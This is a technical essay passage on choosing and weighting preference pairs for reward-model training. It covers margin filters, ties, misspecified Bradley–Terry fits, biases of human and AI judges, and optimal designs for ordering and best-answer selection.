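Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties increases a gap of 0.5 by 49% and a gap of 3 by 33%, so the wide gap appears 5.3 times as large as the narrow one instead of six times. This bias exaggerates fine distinctions relative to coarse ones, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument against filters. Breaking ties at random has the reverse effect, because it shrinks the narrow gap by 25% and the wide one by 15%. Under Davidson's model with the same tie rate, breaking ties at random halves every gap, so the ratios between gaps don't change.

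The same formula describes a filter on graded labels such as Llama 3's if annotators call a preference strong whenever the difference they sense exceeds a threshold. The discarded slight preferences then take the place of ties. On that assumption, dropping them would have made Llama 3's reward model overstate small differences in quality and estimate them less precisely than if the team had kept those labels.

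Liu, Ge and Zhu correct the shrinkage by adjusting the loss for the known error, which requires a guess at θ. A developer who still has the tied labels can do better by fitting a tie model to all the labels. Chen and colleagues build both tie models into DPO, where a win pushes the two answers' rewards apart and a tie pulls them together. In ordinary DPO, a pair with a true win rate of 50% should leave the relative probability of its two answers where the starting model had it. Dropping such pairs removes the evidence for keeping it there. When Chen and colleagues added near-ties to ordinary DPO on translation and summarisation, the trained models did stay closer to their starting point but did worse at the tasks. Adding the ties did not lower performance with either tie model.

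### A wrong model

So far, we have assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so an unfiltered fit can recover the correct values. Real preferences rarely follow the model exactly. When they don't, no single set of values fits every pair, and the fitted values depend on which pairs the developer compared.

Pukdee and colleagues make this precise. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over endless data, equals a constant plus

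the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true win rate ‖ predicted win rate).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another, which is zero only when they are equal. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the model whose predictions are closest to the truth on the pairs that judges compared. This closest model is called a projection. If some model matches every win rate, its divergence is zero for all pairs and the weighting doesn't matter, which is why filtering was harmless with a correct model. If none does, giving one kind of pair more weight improves the predictions for those pairs but worsens them for others.

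The researchers tested the theorem by disturbing artificial preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the projection the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about as close to the projection as they did with undisturbed preferences, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.10. But the predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, against 2.8 without the disturbance. More comparisons bring the scores closer to the projection but don't remove the error caused by the disturbance.

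#### The bias can go either way

Suppose answers differ in one feature, by either 1 or 3 units, and the reward model assumes that the log-odds of preferring an answer are proportional to the difference. The true log-odds rise less than proportionally, from 1.0 for a difference of 1 to 1.5 for a difference of 3. A developer who keeps only the pairs that differ by 3 units will fit a slope of 0.5. The model will then understate the preference in close pairs, predicting a win rate of 62% for a difference of 1 when the true rate is 73%.

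With increasing returns, the error reverses. If the log-odds are 0.2 for a difference of 1 and 3 for a difference of 3, the line through the wide pairs has a slope of 1. It predicts a preference rate of 73% for a difference of 1, when the true rate is 55%, so the learner now exaggerates small differences.

| Pairs used for the fit | Diminishing returns: small difference | Diminishing returns: large difference | Increasing returns: small difference | Increasing returns: large difference |
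|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 73% | 82% | 55% | 95% |
| Wide pairs only | 62% | 82% | 73% | 95% |
| Half of each | 64% | 85% | 68% | 91% |
| Close pairs only | 73% | 95% | 55% | 65% |

Adding close pairs only partly corrects the predictions for small differences. Even with equal numbers of close and wide pairs, the fit lies nearer to the wide pairs' line, because a label affects the slope more when the feature difference is larger. Discarding the wide pairs instead would be no better than discarding the close ones, because predictions would be perfect for small differences but poor for large ones.

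The bias could plausibly go in either direction, and which is more likely in practice is an empirical question. Random lapses, which Christiano and colleagues put at 10% of answers, would produce the diminishing-returns case. They hardly change the win rate in a close comparison, but they cap it at 95% in a wide one, so a true gap of 3 looks like 2.28. A learner trained only on such pairs, with no allowance for lapses, will shrink every gap by 24%, so a gap of 0.5 becomes 0.38. Judges who overlook small flaws but react strongly to large ones would produce the other case. Judges may also favour irrelevant qualities such as length when two answers are close, which would make the win rates on close pairs unreliable.

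The developer can't tell from a filtered dataset which of these is happening. In the example, the line through the wide pairs fits the data perfectly in both cases, so the usual checks of fit wouldn't detect a problem. The developer would have to label a random sample of close pairs and compare the results with the model's predictions. Distinguishing a true win rate of 73% from a predicted 62% takes roughly 150 labels, far fewer than most preference datasets contain.

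### Reweighting the pairs that remain

A developer who wants fewer close pairs can keep a random subset of them and give those pairs more weight. If the filter keeps a pair with known probability k, the developer multiplies that pair's loss by 1/k. On average, the weighted loss then equals the loss over all the pairs, so the target of the fit is the same projection as without a filter. Survey statisticians use this method, called inverse-probability weighting, when they have deliberately sampled some groups less than others.

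Suppose there are 500 close pairs and 500 wide ones, and the developer labels all the wide pairs and a random fifth of the close ones. Each of the 100 close labels gets a weight of 5. In the example with increasing returns, the unweighted fit predicts a win rate of 72% for the small difference. Weighting lowers this to 68%, the same as with the full dataset, but can't lower it to the true 55% because the model still has only one slope.

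The correction makes the learned values less precise. The usual rule for unequal weights divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares, and by this rule the 600 labels give about as much precision as 333 equally weighted ones. If the model is correct, the developer gains nothing in return, since the unweighted fit would also converge to the right values. Weighting is worthwhile only if the developer suspects that the model is wrong.

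Weighting also works for selection on labels, provided that every kind of label has some chance of being kept. For example, keeping all the strong preferences and a random fifth of the slight ones, each given a weight of 5, removes the stretch in the learned values. However, filtering after labeling saves only training time.

A strict margin filter keeps no close pairs, so k is zero and the weight 1/k is undefined. There are no close pairs to give more weight to, and their divergence never enters the average that training minimises. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids dependence on the design by defining its target as the scores that best fit the log-odds of all pairs by least squares, counting every pair equally however often judges compared it. But this also requires an estimate of the win rate for every pair. For pairs that nobody labels, the developer has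 only the model's extrapolation. Keeping even one close pair in twenty at random would provide labels to check it against.

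## When labels on close pairs are unreliable

A close pair is informative only if its label depends on the gap between the two answers, and the calculations so far have assumed that it does. The strongest argument for a margin filter is that judges stop following the Bradley–Terry model when two answers are nearly equal and decide on some other basis.

The worse answer can win because of the ordinary randomness that the model already includes. It can win because a judge makes a careless error, such as clicking the wrong button, which is equally likely to harm either answer. Judges can also systematically favor a property that the developer doesn't want to reward, such as length or being shown first.

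### Careless errors

Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a random 10% of their labels name the wrong answer. If an answer would win with probability p without these errors, it now wins with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The information about the gap is still the squared slope of the win rate divided by the noise variance, which is now

0.64 λ² / (q(1 − q)).

| Gap | Information without errors | Information with 10% errors | Loss |
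|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.147 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 89% |

Careless errors reduce the information in labels most for wide pairs, because the size of a wide gap can be estimated only from how rarely the worse answer wins. At a gap of 3, errors raise the worse answer's win rate from 5% to 14%, so most of its wins are mistakes. Without errors, a label on an even match gives about 5.5 times as much information as a label at a gap of 3, but with errors it gives about 15 times as much. Even when the developer has only one feature's weight to learn, which is the situation that most favoured wide pairs, errors reduce the best gap from 2.4 to about 1.8.

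Carelessness could still justify a filter if judges were careless mainly on close pairs, but they would have to be very careless. About 27% of the labels at a gap of 0.5 would have to be mistakes for such a label to give as little information as an error-free label at a gap of 3. Judges would make that many mistakes if they chose at random more than half the time on close pairs.

### Systematic bias

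Suppose judges have a fixed preference for the longer answer, worth 0.3 in log-odds, and the shorter answer is better by 0.1. The shorter answer is then judged as if it were worse by 0.2, so it wins 45% of the time instead of 52%. Collecting more labels makes this worse. A single label is wrong 55% of the time, a majority of 101 labels is wrong 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 labels is almost always wrong. If the shorter answer were better by 3, the same preference would only lower its win rate from 95% to 94%.

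A bias shared by labelers is the strongest argument for discarding close pairs, because it can make the majority verdict on them wrong however much the developer spends on labels. But discarding them doesn't remove the bias from the learned values. If a fixed taste for length adds 0.3 to the value of every longer answer, a reward model will learn that extra 0.3 from wide pairs too, given enough labels.

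With few labels, the filter does suppress the bias. In the earlier example with 100 labels and a penalty on large weights, filtering cut the learned weight of layout by about half, and it would reduce a small bias toward length by a similar amount. Filtering therefore helps if the fine distinctions in the labels are mostly bias and hurts if they are mostly real preferences.

The argument for filtering out close pairs is stronger if judges consider length only when they can't otherwise decide, because wide pairs would then be free of the bias. Some instructions ask judges to do this. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a comparison in which annotators considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two responses were otherwise tied, although they could also declare a tie. Under such a rule, a label on a close pair mainly reflects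 style, which the developer may or may not want to learn.

Filtering by margin can also make length a better shortcut for predicting the labels when the margin comes from the biased judge. Suppose the true gaps between longer and shorter answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds 0.3 to the longer answer's score. The judge then puts 12% of pairs in the wrong order. A filter that requires a measured gap of at least 1 removes all of these, so the remaining labels are in the right order. However, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is longer rises from 62% to 71%, and a threshold of 2 raises it to 81%. This happens because the bias lifts some pairs over the threshold when the longer answer is better and keeps others below it when the shorter one is better.

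### Consistency and bias in recent data

#### Human judges

People repeat slight preferences less reliably than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten people judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 17 of 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (74%) where they had called it much better. The researchers then dropped the slight preferences and kept 291 clear ones.

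These figures don't show that the slight preferences were less reliable than the Bradley–Terry model allows. A judge who picks one answer 71% of the time will repeat a choice about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), and one who picks it 85% of the time will do so about 74% of the time. The two repeat rates correspond to gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7, where a slight preference gives about 60% more information about the gap than a strong one. The researchers had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, so the slight preferences probably came mostly from trade-off pairs. With so few repeats, though, the difference between 59% and 74% could be due to chance.

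Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how often people agree in HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators grade each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). They set aside one annotator's vote and looked at pairs on which all the others agreed. The set-aside vote matched the others 96% of the time when their average grade was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

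Agreement falls on close pairs, but 96% is still suspiciously high. If the annotators were independent and followed the Bradley–Terry model, agreement that high would imply a score gap of more than 3 on pairs they called nearly equal. The dataset's makers may have already removed many of the votes that disagreed. Neither study can detect a bias that judges share, since judges who always favour longer answers will agree with each other and with themselves.

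#### AI judges

Researchers can test AI judges for bias by changing something that shouldn't matter. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. They then made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, which cut the average difference in length between winner and loser from about 13 words to one. After that change, the longer summary won 57% of the comparisons.

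When the summaries were nearly equal in length, the order of presentation mattered more. Judges who had to pick a winner chose the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time, but would favour each position equally often. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the article before the summaries, it chose the first position in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

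Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they see little difference in quality. This is plausible, but nearly all their summaries were similar, so they couldn't compare close pairs with pairs that differed more. In their data, similarity of wording and meaning hardly predicted which pairs would lead a judge to reverse its choice. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) covers a wider range, using pairs of scientific papers with different review scores. Judges were more consistent when the scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. A margin filter based on such scores would therefore keep many unreliable judgments.

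Other judges showed almost no position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of identical answers, and their preference for the first answer was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. These judges could declare a tie, which probably explains much of the difference. Position bias also depends on which model is judging. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won the majority of repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini.

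Soumik's most worrying result is that most of the AI judges favored formatted answers much more often than people did. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. On average they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. If all the other verdicts went to plain prose, the four judges' rates correspond to log-odds of 1.0 to 3.5. A bias that large can reverse the labels even on pairs with quite wide gaps in quality.

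Position bias is easier to handle than bias from length or formatting. If the developer randomises the order, a fixed preference for the first answer helps each answer equally often, so it makes the labels noisier but doesn't reverse the majority. Randomising doesn't remove bias from length or formatting, because an answer's length and formatting are the same in either position. Developers also can't apply one standard correction, because judges differ. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less.

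### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

Selecting pairs can create bias. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to medical questions by the same amount. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel, and the fitted weight of length is about right. If a selection rule takes mostly coding questions, the errors no longer cancel. A margin filter can have the same effect if wide pairs are more common in one subject.

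Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. Checking a judge against human labels on the full pool doesn't guarantee that its errors balance out on the selected pairs. To address this, they include the bias in the model and choose pairs that help separate it from human preferences.

One approach is to model the log-odds for human judges as w·z, where w holds the weights and z the differences in features, as before. The log-odds for the AI judge are modeled as w·z + a·u, where u holds the differences between the two answers in the properties that sway the judge, and a holds the strength of each bias. The developer estimates w and a together, using many cheap labels from the AI judge and a few from people.

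The information about w and a forms a matrix with three parts. A is the information about the human weights, D is the information about the biases, and C measures how much the two overlap. Because the biases are unknown, the useful information about w is only

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

With one weight, one bias and labels from the AI judge alone, this simplifies to A(1 − ρ²), where ρ measures how closely z and u vary together across the labelled pairs. If ρ is 0.8, only 36% of the apparent information is usable. If ρ is 1, for example because the more accurate answer is always longer by the same amount, the AI judge's labels can't separate accuracy from length, however many there are, and only human labels can determine w.

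The researchers' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, chooses the pairs that provide the most usable information, giving priority to the weights that most affect which answers the language model will write. It sets no minimum margin for a pair. A close pair is worth labelling if its features help to distinguish preference from bias, and some wide pairs may not be worth labelling.

Du and colleagues tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. They used 17 AI judges and 15 budgets, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. The main outcome was regret, a measure of how far the policy based on the learned rewards departs from one based on rewards fitted to separate human data.

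| How pairs were chosen | Mean regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain predicted result | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most information, ignoring the overlap with bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjusted design lowered mean regret by 29.1% compared with an otherwise identical design that ignored the overlap, and it did better in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. The practical benefit is less clear, because accuracy in predicting human choices rose by only 0.06 percentage points. The advantage also narrowed with more labels from the AI judge.

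Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predicted results did much worse than choosing at random. It also did worse than the starting model, which had a regret of 8.86 before any new labels. This supports caution about close pairs. A rule based only on uncertainty ignores how much the answers differ, so it can select near-duplicates, and their labels may consist largely of bias. But the D-optimal design also favors uncertain pairs, and it had half the regret of random selection because it selects pairs that also differ in informative ways.

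The adjusted design works only if the developer knows what sways the judge. In a simulation, the researchers varied how much earlier data they used to learn the form of the bias. With little earlier data, the adjusted design did worse than the one that ignored the overlap. The two did about equally well when there was as much earlier data as new data, and the adjusted design did better when there was twice as much. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers learned the bias from 8,575 comparisons with both human and AI labels, far more than the 512 human labels in the largest budget. A developer with no earlier data would have to pay for a similar set.

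### Repeated labels

Information from independent labels adds up, so a second label on a pair provides about as much information as a first label on another pair of the same kind. The new pair also adds variety, so repeated labels are most useful for finding out why judges disagree.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to do this by comparing how often two different people disagree about a pair with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier verdict. If each verdict is coded as +1 or −1, the difference between the two rates is half the variance of people's stable preferences. In the earlier example, half the population preferred one answer 95% of the time and the other half preferred the other answer equally strongly. Two people chosen at random would disagree 50% of the time, but one person would disagree with their own earlier verdict only 9.5% of the time. If everyone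 were indifferent between the answers, both rates would be 50%. A margin filter based on average votes would discard both the pair that divides people and the pair they are indifferent about.

Few public datasets allow this comparison. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, had to leave out the well-known datasets PRISM and HelpSteer2. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2's published scores are combined, with no record of who gave them. These gaps also make it hard to measure how much repeated labels improve a trained model.

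A developer can get a useful second label from an AI judge by swapping the order of the answers and asking again. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points. Also asking the judge to reason step by step and score each answer against a rubric increased the gain to 7.5 points, bringing agreement to 71.0%. Adding more judges is less reliable because they may share a bias. *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges, warns that biases can compound in ways that correcting each judge separately won't address.

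### Recorded ties

Letting judges declare a tie gives them an alternative to deciding by position or length. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and had the judge assess each criterion before its verdict, disagreement between the two presentation orders fell by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. Disagreement included cases where the judge declared a tie in only one order, so the drop wasn't just reversals turning into one-sided ties. Pairs that judges called equal in both orders were also much easier to identify by their similarity than pairs whose verdicts reversed. These results don't show whether the more consistent labels train a better model.

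Some judges declare ties more often than others. Among the experts who compared paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. A tie can therefore reflect the judge's habits as well as the answers being compared. Developers could allow for this by estimating a separate tie threshold for each judge. They should also record ties instead of discarding them, and train on them with a version of DPO that models ties, such as the one by Chen and colleagues.

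### Graded preferences and margins in the loss

Some developers use close pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. Another approach is to keep every pair in the preference loss but demand less from the weak preferences. The loss for a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b becomes

−log σ(r(a) − r(b) − m),

where m is a target margin. Training then pushes the difference in reward above m, and the developer sets m low for slight preferences and high for strong ones.

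Using margins isn't the same as fitting a statistical model of graded labels, as Khorasani and colleagues point out, and it changes the learned values. Suppose every label on a pair with a true gap of 0.5 has a margin of 1, and every label on a pair with a true gap of 3 has a margin of 3. With plenty of labels, the fitted gaps are 0.89 and 5.95. Both gaps nearly double, so the margins mainly increase the overall scale, though the wider gap grows by a slightly larger factor.

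Two recent papers compare ways to use preference strength. Khorasani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3's human grades. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback's AI ratings. Both papers report how often a reward model preferred the results to those of ordinary DPO, so 50% means no improvement.

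| Training data | Treatment of strong and weak preferences | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Margin equal to the grade | 54.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | The same, with rewards averaged over the length of the answer | 56.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | The same, with a learned noise level for each prompt | 65.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Weight proportional to the rating difference | 53.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Margin equal to the rating difference | 61.3% |
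| UltraFeedback | Margin from comparing random pairs of preferences | 62.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Margin from comparisons that represent every preference equally | 57.8% |

Weighting each preference in proportion to its rating difference is a softer version of a margin filter, since close pairs have little influence. This weighting beat ordinary DPO, but by much less than keeping all pairs at full weight with a suitable margin did. The same was true in a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, where the weighted version won 50.7% of comparisons and the version with margins won 56.9%.

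The last two UltraFeedback methods don't need ratings. A judge sees two preferences and says which is stronger, and training then requires the stronger one to have a larger reward difference. When the developer compares random pairs of preferences, strong preferences have more influence because they appear more often as the stronger one. When every preference appeared equally often in that role, the model became much better at predicting labels on close pairs. Its test accuracy rose to 80%, from 71% with ordinary DPO, but it wrote worse answers than the model trained on random pairs of preferences. The researchers suspect that it overfitted noisy weak preferences. Replacing the judge's verdicts with random ones didn't reduce its accuracy, so the gain may have come from showing close pairs more often rather than from knowing which preferences were stronger. This is some evidence against giving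 close pairs extra weight, but the model still beat ordinary DPO.

Khorasani and colleagues' method learns a noise level for each prompt, which makes training less sensitive to labels on prompts where preferences seem harder to predict. This noise level accounted for most of the improvement, but the researchers caution that it may reflect errors in their preliminary models as well as inconsistent annotators. About 97% of the prompts had only one pair of answers, so the method estimates a prompt's noise level almost entirely from similar prompts. Each result comes from a single training run.

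Margins can also come from the model in training. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced γ-PO, which raises the target margin for pairs the model already separates well and lowers it for the rest. They report an average improvement of 4.4% over the best competing methods on two tests of chatbot quality. They also tested robustness by reversing some of the labels at random. With the original labels, one model's average score was 2.1 points higher with γ-PO than with SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin. The difference was 1.4 points with 10% of labels reversed and 1.6 points with 20% reversed. γ-PO's advantage didn't grow with the number of errors, so resistance to random errors probably isn't the main reason it works. Each training pair matched the best of five answers with the worst, so relatively few pairs would have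 been close.

γ-PO did less well when Khorasani and colleagues tried it on HelpSteer3, winning 54.6% of comparisons against DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and 49.8% with the 8-billion one. β-DPO, which leaves out a fifth of each batch and mostly keeps pairs with typical reward differences, won only 24.5% and 8.7%. The larger model's answers were more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests that the settings didn't suit the data. Sun and colleagues had found that β-DPO improved on DPO with all four models they tested.

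## Matching the choice of pairs to the use of the values

A developer rarely needs every value to the same precision. A ranking depends only on the order of the values. A system that writes eight answers and shows the user one has to identify only the best, and training a language model requires accurate values mainly for the answers the model will go on to write. D-optimal designs, which minimize the size of the joint confidence region for all the values, are reasonable when the developer hasn't settled on a use. Once the use is known, choosing pairs to suit it can require far fewer labels.

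### Ordering every pair

Suppose one estimated gap is 3, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5, and another is 0.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4. The interval around 3 is almost seven times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the order of those two answers is settled. Only the order of the close pair is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D- and G-optimal designs depend only on the widths of the intervals. Such designs can therefore keep collecting labels for pairs whose order is already clear.

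Their alternative takes the position of the interval into account. As before, V is the variance of an estimated gap multiplied by the number of labels N, and d is the true gap. Zhao and Jun choose the design that minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

√V / |d|.

An estimated gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap, d. With N labels the standard error is √(V/N), so for d to be at least two standard errors, N must be at least 4V/d². To meet this standard for the whole ordering, N must be large enough for the pair with the largest V/d², so a good design reduces that largest value.

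Labeling each pair only as often as necessary can require far fewer labels. Suppose there are ten pairs, and a label on one reveals nothing about the others. Nine have a gap of 1 and the tenth has a gap of 0.1. For the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero, each of the nine needs about 20 labels and the tenth needs about 1,600. A D-optimal design labels all ten equally often, so it needs about 16,000 labels in total, compared with about 1,800 when each pair gets only the labels it needs. Zhao and Jun prove a general version for k such pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval needs a number of labels proportional to k/ε², while their rule needs k + 1/ε².

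But nine-tenths of those 1,800 labels go to a pair whose better answer wins only 52.5% of the time. Requiring the right order for every pair makes a mistake at a gap of 0.1 as serious as one at a gap of 3, which few developers would agree with. Zhao and Jun also have to assume that no pair is exactly tied, because the number of labels needed grows without limit as the smallest gap approaches zero.

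#### Which pairs to label

The pair whose order is in doubt is not always the best one to label, because when answers share features, a label on one pair also narrows the estimates for others. In the earlier example, though, where correctness had a weight of 3 and layout a weight of 0.5, the hardest pair to order differs only in layout, and it is also the best one to label. The table shows how many labels are needed for every gap to be at least two standard errors wide.

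| Design | Share of labels on layout-only pairs | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ordering | 88% | 77 |
| D-optimal | 50% | 136 |
| Margin filter at 2, labels split equally between pairs that differ on both features | 0% | 395 |

The best design for ordering gives its remaining labels to pairs in which each answer is better on one feature.

Near-duplicate answers are a different case, because their order can be learned by comparing another pair. Suppose the answers in two pairs differ in the same direction, but by a tenth as much in one pair as in the other. Both the gap and its standard error are then a tenth as large, so √V/|d| is the same for both pairs, and settling the order of one settles the other. The labels should go to the pair with the larger differences, unless its gap is so wide that the result is nearly certain.

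A developer doesn't know the true gaps in advance, so Zhao and Jun's main algorithm works in rounds. It first collects a warm-up sample and fits the weights. In each round it chooses a design for the pairs still in doubt, collects labels, and drops any pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold that halves each round. Dropped pairs no longer affect the goal, but the algorithm can still label them if they help to order the rest. At the end it collects a fresh label for every comparison made in these rounds and fits the final model to those labels alone, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the labels in the fit. This doubles the number of labels the main phase needs. Zhao and Jun also prove that, for gaps within a fixed range, no method can improve on the leading term of their bound by more than a constant factor that depends on the range.

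They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

(half the width of the interval) − |estimated gap|.

For the two intervals at the start of this section, the values are 2 − 3 = −1 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rule picks the close pair. Near-duplicates have narrow intervals because their features hardly differ. Since the rule subtracts instead of dividing, it gives them low scores even when their order is completely unknown, which is probably an advantage for a developer on a budget.

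#### Tests of the ordering rules

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers (Anthropic-HH). They used fixed features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, trained only a final layer of weights, and collected labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection, D-optimal design and three other rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then stopped improving. The rule that always labels the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. This fits the formula, since interval widths matter most when little is known and the gaps matter more later. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimal design's late stall to its not using the labels, but the version they describe does depend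 on the current estimates, through p(1 − p).

A test on artificial data, with 100 pairs and 15 features, shows how a preference for close pairs can fail. Sixty pairs had gaps between 0.61 and 1.00. The other forty were near-duplicates with gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09, and apart from these small differences in value, they all differed along a single direction. A label on one of the forty carries less than 3% as much information about the weights as a label on one of the sixty. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is not quite the same as being in the right order. Always labelling the pair with the smallest estimated gap sent most labels to the near-duplicates and left many of the other sixty pairs unsettled, so this rule did much worse than any other. The round-based algorithm settled the most pairs at both budgets, 10,048 and 20,000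 labels. A margin filter would also have avoided the near-duplicates, but the algorithm did so without a threshold and could still label a close pair whose features differed a lot.

Earlier work on ranking used D-optimality directly. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose which prompts to send to people, who rank all the answers to each. With two answers per prompt, this means choosing pairs. They extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single comparisons to lists to show that a D-optimal design over lists also minimises the largest prediction error on any list. With k features, such a design needs at most k(k + 1)/2 different lists, however many are available.

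Mukherjee and colleagues judge their method, Dope, by the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. If people score the answers instead of ranking them, the chance of getting a pair with gap d wrong after n lists is at most 2·exp(−d²n/(8k)). A pair with half the gap therefore needs four times as many lists for the same guarantee. But the design does not depend on the gaps, and they acknowledge that it "may not be optimal for ranking".

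Dope still did much better than the alternatives tested. On 2,000 questions with five answers each, it needed 150 rankings to match the closest competitor's result with 500. On 2,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, it needed 300 labels to match the closest competitors' results with 1,000. The feedback in both tests came from a simulated judge that followed the assumed model exactly, so these results don't show how well the method works with careless or biased judges.

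Of the three uses, ordering is the one a margin filter harms most directly, because the filter removes the close pairs, whose order is still in doubt. A threshold makes more sense as part of the goal. A developer could decide that pairs with a gap below 0.2 need not be in the right order, but still collect labels on them where those labels help order other pairs. In the ten-pair example, this would cut the total from about 1,800 labels to about 180.

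### Finding the best answer

A reward model might correctly rank the best of three answers first but be unable to tell which of the other two is better. A measure that counts only the value of the chosen answer would still give this model a perfect score. Zhao and Jun use this example to criticize such measures, because they think a reward model should represent finer preferences as well. But the measure suits a system that generates several answers and shows the user only the top-scoring one. For that system, labels that order the second and third answers would be wasted.

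*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) selects comparisons for a reward model that will be used to pick the best answer to each prompt. It measures regret, the difference in value between the best answer and the one the reward model ranks first, on the prompt where this difference is largest. It uses regret rather than the chance of finding the best answer because two answers can be almost equally good. Choosing the second-best answer then does little harm, while proving which one is better could take an enormous number of labels.

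Regret also depends on the widths of the intervals. If the reward model scores answer b above a when a is better, its estimate of the gap between them has the wrong sign. Its error on that gap is then at least as large as the gap itself, which is the value lost by choosing b. Regret therefore can't exceed the largest error on any gap between answers to the same prompt. Scheid and colleagues choose the design that minimises a bound on this error, which is a form of G-optimality.

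To see which mistakes matter, suppose the estimated gap between two answers has a normally distributed error with standard error s. The expected loss from choosing between them is the true gap multiplied by the chance of getting their order wrong.

| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 46% | 0.05s |
| 0.5s | 31% | 0.15s |
| 0.75s | 23% | 0.17s |
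| 1s | 16% | 0.16s |
| 2s | 2% | 0.05s |
| 3s | 0.1% | 0.004s |

The expected loss is largest when the gap between two answers is about three-quarters of the standard error, s. Mistakes are more common at smaller gaps, but each one loses less, and at larger gaps they are rare. As labels accumulate, s falls, so the largest expected losses come from increasingly close pairs. Excluding pairs below a fixed margin therefore becomes harder to justify as the reward model improves, unless other pairs provide the missing information.

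Comparing two good answers can be uninformative. Scheid and colleagues give the example of two top answers that lie in the same region of the feature space. Comparing them reveals little about the weights, and comparing either with a different, worse answer reveals more. Two top answers that differ in content would not have this problem.

Scheid and colleagues prove that with k features and T labels, regret is at most of order k/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can guarantee a better rate. Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many labels. The upper bound applies only once T reaches k², which is nearly 17 million labels for a final layer with 4,096 features. The theorem can therefore guide the choice of design, but it doesn't predict how real reward models will perform. The paper reports no experiments.

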